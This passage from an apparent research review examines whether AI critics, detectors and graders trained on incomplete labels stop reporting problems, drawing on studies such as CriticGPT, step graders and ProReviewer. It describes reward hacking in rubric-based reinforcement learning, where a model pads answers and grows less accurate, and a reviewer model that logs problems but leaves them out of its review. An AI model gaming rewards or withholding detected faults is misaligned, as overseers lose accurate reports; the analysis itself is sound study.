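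Because the deletions were random, this experiment also tests the formula. The labelling rate is the share of labels that remain, so once more than half are missing, no name should reach a probability of 0.5 and the tagger should find almost nothing. On news text, F1 was 89.0 with 30% of the labels missing, 82.9 with 40%, 79.0 with 50% and 63.8 with 60%. The decline steepened around the predicted point, but the tagger still found many names with 60% of the labels missing, possibly because it had not fitted the false negatives exactly.

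Recent work often uses a language model as the annotator. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large models label text and then fine-tuned smaller models on the labels. To see whether the annotator's mistakes carried over, they also had it label the test text, which the small model had not trained on. The annotator had also missed 78.9% of the names that the small model missed. The overlap was 63.4% for invented names and 55.1% for names assigned to the wrong type.

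The small model may have learned from the labeller to miss certain names, but some names could be hard for both. The overlap analysis can't separate these explanations because it doesn't check how often a small model trained on clean labels misses the same names. Other results from the study suggest that the labels were at least partly responsible. On the OntoNotes dataset, the same kind of small model reached an F1 of 82.0 with clean labels and only 65.5 with the labeller's. In another experiment, Merdjanovska and colleagues used the correct answers to find every wrong training label, then excluded those words from the loss without correcting them. F1 rose close to the clean-label result, so the model could learn most of what it needed from the remaining labels, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The excluded mistakes included invented and misclassified names as well as missed ones,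 so omissions account for only part of the gain.

### Vulnerability detectors trained on a few types

A study of code offers an apparent counterexample. In *From Generalist to Specialist*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small code model, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, into five separate detectors, each trained on functions with a single type of vulnerability and an equal number of clean functions. They then ran all five on a test set with 1,488 vulnerable functions of many types and 29,559 clean ones. All five flagged hundreds of functions with types of vulnerability they weren't trained on, which should have been rare if training on one type had taught them to pass over the others.

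A detector that raises many false alarms will flag other types by accident, so it is more useful to compare its flag rate on those types with its rate on clean code. The shares in this table are calculated from the counts that Al Atiiq and colleagues report.

| Type in the training data | Own type flagged | Other types flagged | Clean code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | 91.3% | 26.8% | 14.7% |
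| Out-of-bounds write | 90.9% | 44.1% | 26.3% |
| Memory-bounds errors in general | 85.8% | 32.2% | 16.3% |
| Improper input validation | 76.3% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Use after free | 83.7% | 21.3% | 14.8% |

Every detector flagged other types more often than clean code, so false alarms don't explain all of those flags. But the detectors were much less sensitive to other types, with a d′ of only 0.3 to 0.7, compared with about 1.9 to 2.4 on their own. Much of the transfer was to closely related types. The out-of-bounds read detector flagged 39% of out-of-bounds writes, which also come from a missing bounds check. It flagged only 14% of use-after-free errors, where a program uses memory it has already released, which is no higher than its rate on clean code. SQL injections and loop errors have little in common, so a detector trained on injections would probably transfer poorly to the shop's loop.

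These results don't contradict the derivation, because the other types were absent from the training data. No out-of-bounds write was labeled "clean", for example, so nothing trained the out-of-bounds read detector not to flag one. The experiment shows that training on a narrow set of examples doesn't by itself make a detector treat everything else as harmless. To test the effect of scoped labels, the clean half of the training data would have needed to include functions with other vulnerabilities. Al Atiiq and colleagues also didn't report how often the original model flagged each type, so the figures don't show whether training raised or lowered those rates.

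Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, compare models before and after fine-tuning. They trained three models on each of five vulnerability datasets and tested them on 834 samples from the Linux kernel, half of them vulnerable and half patched. For each sample, they checked whether the training labels covered its type of vulnerability. If the labels had taught the models to ignore uncovered types, detection of those types should have worsened relative to the covered ones. Instead, detection changed by similar amounts on both. Qwen3-4B improved on both, largely because it had declined to answer most questions before training and gave verdicts afterward. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both.

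Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that fine-tuning moved the models' thresholds without improving their understanding. Before training, for example, Llama 3.1 flagged 31% of the older vulnerable samples and correctly passed 68% of the patched ones. After training on the PrimeVul dataset, it flagged 1% and passed 98%. After training on VDISC instead, it flagged 90% and passed 7%. A change this broad could easily hide a smaller one that affected only the types the training didn't cover.

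The study is also weak evidence against suppression, because the models could barely detect problems in the first place. The best overall accuracy was 52.1%, and guessing would give 50%.

A harder task in the same study is closer to a critic's job because the models had to name the type of vulnerability. After training on VDISC labels, which cover five types, two of the models ranked the correct type first 33.3 percentage points more often on samples of those types, and the third did so 26.7 points more often. Outside the five types, accuracy stayed flat or fell slightly. This fits the view that scoped training improves the named skill without affecting others, but the comparison uses only 15 samples of the covered types, so the gains amount to five more correct answers for two models and four for the third. The models also rarely named the exact type before training, so their accuracy had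 little room to fall.

Training on Devign, whose labels mark code as vulnerable or not but never name a type, had a more drastic effect. Llama 3.1's accuracy at naming the broad family of a vulnerability fell by 49 points on samples from 2025. Zibaeirad and Vieira call this catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the new training erased old knowledge. But the same model gave a yes-or-no verdict on only about 4% of the older samples, so it may have stopped giving usable answers of any kind. Testing the model with a choice between two families would help show whether it lost the knowledge or just stopped answering in a usable format.

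### From detectors to written critiques

Most of these detectors give a score or verdict for each item, whereas a critic writes a list and determines where it ends. The nearest equivalent is in image recognition. *Pix2seq* (Chen, Saxena and colleagues, 2021) used the same loss as a language model to train a model to list the objects in a photograph, with a few tokens for each object's position and category and an end marker after the last one. The model tended to end its list before it had named every object.

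Chen and colleagues thought the model probably stopped early because annotators had missed some objects and because it was unsure about others. When they lowered the probability of the end marker, the model found more objects but also produced more duplicates and mistakes, so it could name some objects that it normally left out. Sampling tokens also found more objects than always choosing the most probable one, as the arithmetic above would suggest. The experiment doesn't show how much of the early stopping came from the annotators' omissions, because it has no comparison with complete labels.

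Suppression could be weaker or stronger in a critic than in Pix2seq. Pix2seq learned to list objects entirely from annotated images, whereas a critic has habits from earlier training that a short round of fine-tuning may not undo. But suppression could also be stronger, because a critic has no separate output for loop errors that training could lower on its own. Training instead makes words such as "Also" less likely, and those words could introduce a remark about anything. Scoped training might therefore make a critic say less about every kind of secondary problem, including kinds that never appeared in the training code.

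If training lowers a classifier's output for a category, the classifier reports that category less often wherever it is used. A critic, however, may stay silent about a problem only under prompts like those in its training. None of these experiments trained a model on scoped labels and then asked it for every problem it could find, so they can't show whether a critic would still stay silent when asked that way.

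## Critics and step graders trained on one flaw, the first error or a capped list

The most direct test of suppression would train a critic on examples that each contain several problems but have labels for only one kind, then compare how often it reports the others before and after training. Each study in this section ran only part of that test. Some trained models on labels that covered the planted bugs or stopped at the first mistake. Another recorded which problems a model had detected before it wrote its review. The studies usually lack a score for the same model before training, a list of the unlabelled problems, or a check that the model could still detect them.

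### Code with planted bugs

CriticGPT dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current reviewers, but the code it was trained on resembled the shop function. That code contained bugs the raters knew about and possibly others they didn't.

The contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this. The contractor who had planted the bug then compared four critiques of the code, three written by models and a "gold critique" consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions.

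Contractors gave each critique separate scores from 1 to 7 for catching the planted bug, comprehensiveness (missing no clear and severe problem anywhere in the code), nitpicks, invented problems and wordiness. Finally, they judged how good the critique was overall compared with the other three, and the reward model learned to predict only this ranking.

The reward had no narrow scope on paper. The instructions told contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, so a critique that found a second real bug should have ranked higher. But contractors could give credit for the second bug only if they recognised that it was real. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs partly because they expected contractors to have trouble checking obscure claims and noticing important issues that the critiques had missed. Contractors also agreed much more on whether a critique included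 the planted bug than on whether it was comprehensive. And they tended to overrate their own gold critiques, which described only the planted bugs. These factors probably made the reward favour the planted bugs, but the study doesn't measure by how much.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that nobody had planted, using programs that a ChatGPT rater had earlier marked down for a clear fault. These faults were less severe than the planted ones and easier for people to find. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

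Those figures are for the full system, which searches over many critiques. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, even though it caught more of the planted ones. McAleese and colleagues write that in practice CriticGPT "learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among the planted bugs, which sounds very much like suppression caused by the choice of training bugs.

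CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, but ChatGPT then received more data and computation, so the comparison behind that remark is not a before-and-after test. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT for about as long as CriticGPT. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on the naturally occurring bugs, even without the search. Training on planted bugs thus produced a better code critic than a similar amount of general training did.

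A critic's average recall could rise even if it catches fewer of the rare types of bug. Suppose both critics would catch 40% of every type, but training on planted bugs raises one critic's recall to 60% on common types and lowers it to 20% on rare ones. If common types make up 80% of the test set, that critic's overall recall rises to 52%. McAleese and colleagues' figures combine all types of bug, so a loss on rare types remains possible.

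The search gives some evidence about why the critic left bugs out. Each CriticGPT comment begins by quoting a passage of the code. The search program makes the model start such a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then deletes their end markers, so that the model has to begin another comment. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

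reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

The search made CriticGPT more comprehensive on both planted and natural bugs. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model could already identify at least some of the bugs it had left out. Similarly, Pix2seq identified more objects when its developers lowered the probability of the end marker. Before the search, CriticGPT also had the high precision and reduced recall that a raised threshold would produce.

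So the critic seems to have detected some of the bugs it didn't report. But a critic that writes more comments is also more likely to hit a bug by chance, and the search adds the reward model's judgement to the critic's. The search also helped ChatGPT, so the model trained on planted bugs was not the only one that stopped early.

It is unknown how often CriticGPT reported other bugs in the code that contained the planted ones, because the contractors had no list of those other bugs to check against. CriticGPT's critiques of the altered code were rated more comprehensive than ChatGPT's, but the planted bug was a clear and severe problem, so catching it would have improved that rating even if CriticGPT had become less likely to report other problems.

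CriticGPT was trained on bugs planted in code but also reported real problems in quite different work, which is evidence against a very broad silence outside the training scope. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic, without the search, on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". Most of these tasks had nothing to do with code. Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't count the problems in these answers that the critic didn't report.

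McAleese and colleagues also tried to measure what the model could detect, regardless of what it wrote in its critiques. They trained classifiers to tell altered code from good code and compared them with the critics. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. Failing one detection test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect a bug, and an experimenter who relied on such a classifier could easily be wrong to conclude that scoped training had destroyed detection.

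### Mathematical solutions marked up to the first error

A step grader, or process reward model, marks each step separately, so in principle it can report any number of mistakes, but its training labels usually stop at the first one.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a grader trained on about 800,000 step labels from 75,000 solutions. About 95% of the labels came from a phase in which the task ended as soon as the labeller marked a step incorrect. In the earlier phase, labellers marked several candidates for the next step and the solution continued from a good one, so later steps normally didn't build on a mistake.

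Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake partly to make a fair comparison with graders trained only on whether the final answer was right. For a wrong solution, both kinds of grader learn that a mistake exists, and the step grader also learns where the first one is. Labels for later mistakes would have given the step grader a further advantage. Stopping there also kept down the cost of labelling.

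The effect of labels that stop at the first mistake depends on whether training leaves the later steps out of the loss or counts them as wrong. Lightman and colleagues' training leaves them out. Each training example is a solution cut off just after a labelled step, and the grader predicts that step's label. No example ends at a step after the first mistake, so the grader's predictions for those steps don't affect the loss. Training doesn't reward the grader for passing later mistakes, but it also gives it no practice at judging steps that build on a wrong one.

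The trained grader still gives probabilities for those later steps, because it scores a whole solution in one pass. Lightman and colleagues score each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps are correct. If the third step gets 0.05, the solution's score can't exceed 0.05, whatever probability the fourth step gets. Their main result, that the grader picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, therefore doesn't show whether it detects later mistakes.

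There is also a practical reason to stop, which a small example makes clear. Two people buy three shirts at $12 each, use a $5 coupon and split the bill. A model writes:

1. The shirts cost 3 × 12 = $38.
2. The coupon brings this down to 38 − 5 = $33.
3. Each person pays 33 ÷ 2 = $15.

The first step is wrong. The second is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and labellers could reasonably disagree about how to mark it. The third makes a new mistake, since half of 33 is 16.5. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the difficulty of marking steps that follow an error as their reason for labelling nothing after the first one. Their labels for a solution are either all ones or a run of ones followed by a single zero.

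Duan and colleagues applied the same limit when choosing training data. To save money, they paid for labels from a stronger model only when their grader was uncertain about a solution. But they counted its uncertainty only up to the first error it predicted, so uncertainty about later steps never led to more labels. Their test, ProcessBench, also measures only whether a grader finds the first wrong step, so a grader that could no longer detect later mistakes would score just as well.

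Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, do count later parts of the solution as wrong, because their grader judges the whole solution so far rather than just the latest step. Once the solution contains an error, every longer portion of it contains one too. The table shows what each approach would teach a grader about the shirts example, alongside a label that covers every step.

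| Step | Lightman and Duan | Jia | Every step labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 12 = 38 | wrong | contains an error | new mistake |
| 2. 38 − 5 = 33 | no label | contains an error | follows from a wrong number |
| 3. 33 ÷ 2 = 15 | no label | contains an error | new mistake |

Jia and colleagues don't use step labels in training. They use only whether the final answer is right, and combine the grader's error probabilities for all portions, p₁ to p_T, into one prediction for the solution:

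Σ w_t p_t, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t/α)

The weights add up to one, and a small α concentrates them on the portions with the highest predicted error probabilities. With α at 0.2 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the combined prediction is about 0.89, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. Every portion keeps some weight, so when the final answer is wrong, training also raises the error probabilities of portions after the first mistake. A second mistake does not change the target, which is already "contains an error".

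None of these graders shows suppression. Training for Lightman's and Duan's graders excludes later mistakes, and Jia's grader can't report them because its output, "contains an error", means the same after one mistake as after three. A simple test could show whether such graders can still detect a second mistake. An experimenter could correct the first step, carry the right number through, and check whether the grader now marks the division as wrong. If it does, the grader could still detect that mistake, but the earlier one kept this ability from showing.

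The same labels would be riskier for training a critic that writes prose. If the developer turned each label into a sentence such as "Step 1 is wrong because 3 × 12 is 36", the end marker would come right after it. Training would then push the critic to stop before it reached the later mistakes, rather than just leaving them out of the loss.

### Capped lists and single comments

In translation work, a cap on marked errors can apply to each segment, usually about a sentence. Unlike a security-only label, such a cap doesn't consistently exclude any one kind of error.

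Suppose the cap is five and annotators must keep the most severe errors. A misplaced comma then gets a label in a good translation but not in a terrible one. If 100 segments contain a misplaced comma and ten of them also have five or more worse errors, annotators label 90 of the commas. Elkan and Noto's formula implies that a model that fits these labels learns 0.9 times the true probability of a comma error, averaged over all segments. That would move few errors below a threshold of 0.5. A model that can recognise the terrible segments could learn the more precise rule of mentioning commas except in those segments.

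If annotators instead marked the first five errors, the unlabelled errors would cluster at the ends of bad segments. A model might then learn to stop after five remarks, whatever their severity. Both habits limit the number of reports, so they would leave the most errors unreported in the worst work. To distinguish such a limit from a lost ability to detect errors, an experimenter could correct the five labelled errors and run the model again. A model that had only been limiting its reports would now report the sixth error.

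Code-review data can impose a tighter limit. Researchers often build it by pairing a code change with a single comment from a human reviewer. If the change has two faults, the pair includes a label for at most one of them. Any comment the reviewer made about the other fault would have to go into a separate pair.

The comment may not name a fault at all. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) checked a random sample of 383 pairs from a widely used dataset with 117,739 training pairs. Two reviewers assessed whether each comment was useful feedback that a model could be expected to produce from the change alone. They decided that 184 (48%) were not.

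| Problem with the comment | Pairs | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't call for a change | 98 | A question that suggests no modification |
| It depends on missing context | 61 | A remark about code outside the visible change |
| Its meaning is unclear | 25 | An incomplete or vague remark |

Each of these could affect a critic differently. If the label for the shop function were "Why did you rename this variable?", fine-tuning would push the critic to ask only that question and not mention the injection or the loop. Enough labels like this could make it less likely to report faults of every type, even ones it can see. Comments that depend on missing context could have the opposite effect. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on such comments would learn to guess at a review, which would produce false alarms.

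These are predictions about training, since the audit examined only the data. It also didn't count faults the comments left out, so the 48% doesn't estimate how many labels are incomplete. A comment can be clear, useful and easy to infer from the change but still leave out a worse bug two lines below.

For the same reason, cleaning the dataset wouldn't make the labels complete. Centellas-Claros and colleagues had two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, sort suitable pairs from unsuitable ones. Describing the categories of unsuitable comment in the prompt hardly helped. Even a perfect filter would only sort the comments that reviewers wrote, so someone would have to review the code again to find the faults they didn't mention.

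### Problems noted in a log but left out of the review

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a model to review scientific papers. The model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims to verify, open questions and notes. It updates an entry when it finds new evidence, for example by changing a claim's status from "supported" to "weak". Each strength and weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log. If a problem appears in the log but not in the review, the model detected it but didn't report it.

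Fang and colleagues tested ProReviewer on 115 papers from an earlier study, in which Gurevych and a co-author had inserted one error into each paper. The error altered a finding, a result or a conclusion, and a review counted as successful if it mentioned the error among the paper's weaknesses. They also tested three systems fine-tuned from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same training data, and three that prompted a much larger model without further training.

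| System | Model | Inserted errors reported |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 8B, fine-tuned | 2% |
| DeepReview | 8B, fine-tuned | 5% |
| ReviewRL | 8B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 8B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 27% |
| AgentReview | 397B, prompted | 15% |
| TreeReview | 397B, prompted | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397B, prompted | 21% |

The scores of 2% and 5% could mean that fine-tuning on conference reviews taught the models to pass over logical errors, which human reviewers presumably often miss or don't raise. But the comparison doesn't include the 8B model before fine-tuning, which might have done no better. Fang and colleagues attribute the low scores to difficulty finding inconsistencies between sections, which would be a problem of detection.

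A score for the untrained model would have been hard to interpret anyway. When Fang and colleagues ran that model inside ProReviewer in a different test, only 27.8% of its reviews followed the required format. Many of its misses would therefore have come from badly formatted reviews rather than from an inability to detect problems.

Fang and colleagues sampled 50 missed errors of each kind and read the logs and reviews. In about half the cases where someone had altered a result, the model failed to detect the error because it had not checked the changed number against the table or figure. Altered findings that reversed cause and effect were the hardest to catch.

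For altered conclusions, by contrast, in 44% of the misses the log recorded the inconsistency but the review left it out in favour of other weaknesses. In one example, the log marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the review criticised only missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove parts of a system to see what they contribute).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the model noticed an altered conclusion. It reported 27% of them and failed to report the other 73%. If the sample of unreported cases was typical, 44% of those cases, or about 32% of all altered conclusions, appeared in the log but were not reported. The model would then have detected about 59% of altered conclusions and reported fewer than half of those it detected.

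The log is therefore direct evidence that the model detected problems without reporting them, but not of suppression as defined here, because there is no earlier reporting rate to compare with. The training gave the model little reason to include every logged problem in the review, because the reward didn't check whether it had. One part of the reward checked that the review had a summary, a score, at least one strength and at least one weakness. For another part, a language model judged the review's technical depth and how well it tied its criticisms to the paper. A review with three well-argued weaknesses could therefore score as well as one that added a fourth, even if the fourth was the most serious.

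Reviewers also have to choose which weaknesses to mention, since a paper can have more small faults than are worth listing. An overstated conclusion is more than a small fault, but the study doesn't report how many of the omitted entries were important.

Fang and colleagues' audit of the log wouldn't have caught these omissions. They took 120 points from finished reviews, checked whether the cited entries supported them, and found that 98.3% were supported. An audit for omissions would have to start from the serious problems in the log and count how many appear in the review.

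A model's instructions and workflow can also change how much it reports, without any training. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields. When a single prompt asked GPT-5.5 to review a whole paper and return every issue, it caught 59.8% of the inserted errors. An open-source review system that uses the same model to check one passage at a time, while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims, caught 71.6%. The gain was much larger for faulty reasoning, where the rate rose from 36.8% to 68.4%.

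The model's weights were the same in both cases, so a model that misses an error in a single-pass review may still be able to find it. The miss doesn't prove that the model noticed the error and kept quiet, since going passage by passage may have made it read more carefully. These errors differed from those in ProReviewer's test, so the percentages can't be compared across the two studies. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a commercial product that gives only high-priority comments, about seven per paper, so its design may explain why it omits a minor error.

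### From one error to a list

An output format alone can prevent a model from reporting a problem. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) studied critics that compare an AI-generated image with its prompt and tell an editing program what to fix. Their baseline was the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL, used without further training. For each image, it could name one error, keep the image unchanged, or set it aside for review. Of 1,339 faulty images intended for training, 367 needed two edits, and the baseline could not report both errors however well it understood the image.

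Agarwal and colleagues replaced this format with a list of edits, each of which could add, remove, recolour or move an object. They tried the list with the model before and after fine-tuning. The training labels came from GenEval, a benchmark that specifies what each image must contain and uses an object detector to find errors. A program turned the detector's findings into a full list of edits for every faulty image.

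The table shows the critics' results on 2,212 test images. For the baseline, the flagged images include those it set aside for review. A diagnosis counts as exact if the critic's edits match the whole correct list.

| Critic | Faulty images flagged | Correct images flagged | Exact diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error, untrained | 87.6% | 11.1% | – |
| List of edits, untrained | 91.4% | 22.0% | 33.3% |
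| List of edits, trained | 89.0% | 6.5% | 70.8% |

When allowed to give a list, the untrained model flagged twice as many correct images but only slightly more faulty ones. It named at least one right edit in 43.6% of the faulty images. The baseline scored 42.3% on a looser test that compared only the type of error. Removing the old format's limit therefore brought no clear gain. If the baseline had detected many second errors and only lacked space to report them, the list should have helped more.

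The prompt format and underlying model were the same before and after training on full lists, so the training caused the difference. This shows that a critic can learn to write accurate lists from complete labels. Agarwal and colleagues didn't ask about each requirement separately, so we can't tell whether the model had earlier failed to detect the errors or had detected them without listing them.

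Some of the improvement may also come from the critic learning what usually goes wrong with each type of prompt. A rule that ignored the image and always gave the most common edits for the prompt type exactly diagnosed 49.1% of the faulty images. The trained critic did far better than the rule at noticing misplaced objects, but slightly worse at counting (73% against 76%). About half of the counting failures in the training data needed two edits, so it is least certain that the critic relied on the image when it gave long lists.

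The labels were complete only for what GenEval checks, namely objects, numbers, colours and positions. An image of a dog that met these requirements would be labelled "keep" even if the dog had five legs. Because correct images were scarce, Agarwal and colleagues showed the critic each one three times as often as each faulty image, which would have tripled the weight of any such label. As with SecureReviewer's "Non-Issue" examples, the critic would learn that a flawed example is clean. The task partly justifies this, since the critic's job is to check the image against the prompt.

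A small change to this setup could provide the missing experiment. Researchers could delete one kind of edit, such as recolouring, from the training lists of images that also contain other edits, and exclude images where it is the only edit. They could then train a critic on the shortened lists and count how often it reports wrong colours in new images. They could compare that rate with the critic's rate before training and with the rate of the critic trained on full lists, which would show the effect of training without the omissions. If the critic trained on shortened lists reported fewer wrong colours, asking it directly about the colour of each object would show whether it could still detect them.

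## Rubrics that list only some of what can go wrong

GenEval checks each image against a fixed list of requirements. Rubrics do much the same for written answers that no program can check, such as medical advice. Developers now often use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model writes the search function for the online shop, and the developer grades the code against three criteria.

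| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| The function keeps the customer's text separate from the SQL command | +5 |
| It searches only the customer's own items | +3 |
| It saves the customer's searches to a public log | −2 |

Positive weights are for things the code should do, and negative weights are for things it shouldn't. Another model, the grader, reads the code and the rubric and answers 1 for each criterion that holds and 0 for each that doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these answers into a reward between 0 and 1:

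[Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight and g is the grader's answer. Code that meets both positive criteria and keeps no public log earns (5 + 3 + 2)/10 = 1. It earns 1 even if its loop writes past the end of the list, because no criterion mentions the loop.

The training compares each answer's score with the average for 16 answers to the same prompt. If all 16 versions of the search function score 1, training doesn't favour the correct loops over the faulty ones. If the faulty loops happen to occur in versions that score well for other reasons, training makes those loops more common.

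An incomplete rubric does lasting damage only because it omits the same criteria every time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a training method that hides a random share of the criteria at each step. Every criterion still counts some of the time, so averaged over many steps, this changes only the scale of the training signal. A criterion that nobody wrote never contributes to that signal, just like a kind of problem that no label mentions.

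An incomplete rubric could affect two models. The grader might not report the loop error, and the model that writes the code might make more such errors because it isn't rewarded for avoiding them. The grader is usually an ordinary language model whose weights don't change, so it can't learn to stay silent. The model in training does learn from the scores, and it may learn neglect, which means it stops avoiding a fault in its own work. Neglect differs from suppression because a model that writes faulty loops might still report them when reviewing someone else's code. The two are the same only if the model in training is itself a critic, and then the effect depends on how the reward treats findings that aren't on the list.

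### Graders that keep to the list

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion its rubric doesn't contain. Developers usually don't want evaluators to go beyond the rubric anyway. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) counts it as an error when a grader adds requirements. In one example, a grader replaced the rubric's criterion with a general norm and rewarded an answer for being in the same language as the prompt. By this standard, a grader that ignores the shop's loop is grading correctly.

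Gaps in a rubric are also hard to spot by reading it. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) list "missing criteria" as one of nine kinds of rubric failure. They deleted half the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics and had a panel of simulated experts judge whether each remaining criterion was essential. The average rating held steady because those criteria were as good as before.

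### A grader with three categories

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies the grader built into a commercial agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The grader gave each conversation a pass or fail on three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall.

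Human reviewers then read the transcripts. In one batch they found nine recurring faults, and the gate had caught two, a recall of 22%. In a second batch, of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate had caught none. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 6% to 55% in the first batch and from 0% to 14% in the second. Only one analyst reviewed the second batch. The conversations came from a test program that favoured situations the gate handles badly, so recall with real customers might be higher.

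Across all batches, the reviewers identified 30 recurring faults, and half of them belonged to areas for which the grader had no category.

| Area without a category | Recurring faults |
|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart and the conversation | 8 |
| Safeguards, such as confirming an order | 3 |
| Recovering when a conversation goes off course | 2 |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 |

In one test, a customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through the conversation and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before confirming. If it doesn't, the grader has no suitable place to record the failure.

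A closed schema, which gives the grader a fixed set of fields to fill in, can therefore cause silence without any training. A grader that notices the allergy problem has to put it in a category where it doesn't belong or leave it out. The grader can still detect the problem, so adding a "safety" field could bring the report back immediately. If training had suppressed the report, the new field might stay empty.

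The free-text notes give some idea of what the coffee grader would have reported with more categories. It wrote a note about 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search classed 114 of these notes as describing faults in the cart or order confirmation, and the grader had filed 113 of those under "brand voice". A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent had a problem with its tone.

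None of the 125 notes made the gate fail a conversation, because the gate didn't use the grader's scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The recall figures of 22% and 0% therefore measure the gate. Adding categories to the grader wouldn't have raised them unless the gate had also used the grader's scores.

The notes also don't prove that the grader detected the faults, because Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many notes were correct. The grader wrote notes on 57% of conversations. Two people read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the grader's output. One found faults in only 15 and the other in only 9, although each missed faults that the other caught. Many of the notes may have been false alarms.

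### What one model learned from incomplete rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the model that learns from the scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models regraded the answers, which helped separate the grader's mistakes from gaps in the rubric.

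The weak grader made many mistakes. Late in its medical run, all three reference models rejected 65% of the criteria it had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. So a grader can overlook a fault even when the rubric lists it. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this directly by deleting the passages of an answer that satisfied a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time.

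However, a more accurate grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. In the medical run with the stronger grader, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
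| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

These judges had no rubric for the individual question, but their instructions listed the qualities to rate. They also had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may explain some of their preference for the original model's shorter answers.

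Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics called for too much content and did too little to discourage errors. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something (such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor), and absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something (such as a false statement). Presence criteria carried about ten times as much weight. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead someone.

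| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The small drop for absence criteria combines two opposite changes. Satisfaction of criteria for checking correctness rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, while satisfaction of those that forbid something specific, such as inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%. The rubrics covered all of these faults, though with little weight, so the table doesn't show what happened to faults that no criterion mentioned. The sharp fall in conciseness is probably better evidence about those faults, because the rubrics put little weight on avoiding padding.

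The number of incorrect claims rose during training, but so did the total number of claims, as the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the trained model satisfied more presence criteria on a given prompt, its answer tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect had almost no relationship with presence satisfaction (−0.01). For example, if an answer grows from 20 claims with two wrong to 50 claims with five wrong, it contains more false claims, but the error rate is still 10%. The correlations are therefore better explained by the model learning to write longer answers than by it learning to give accuracy less weight.

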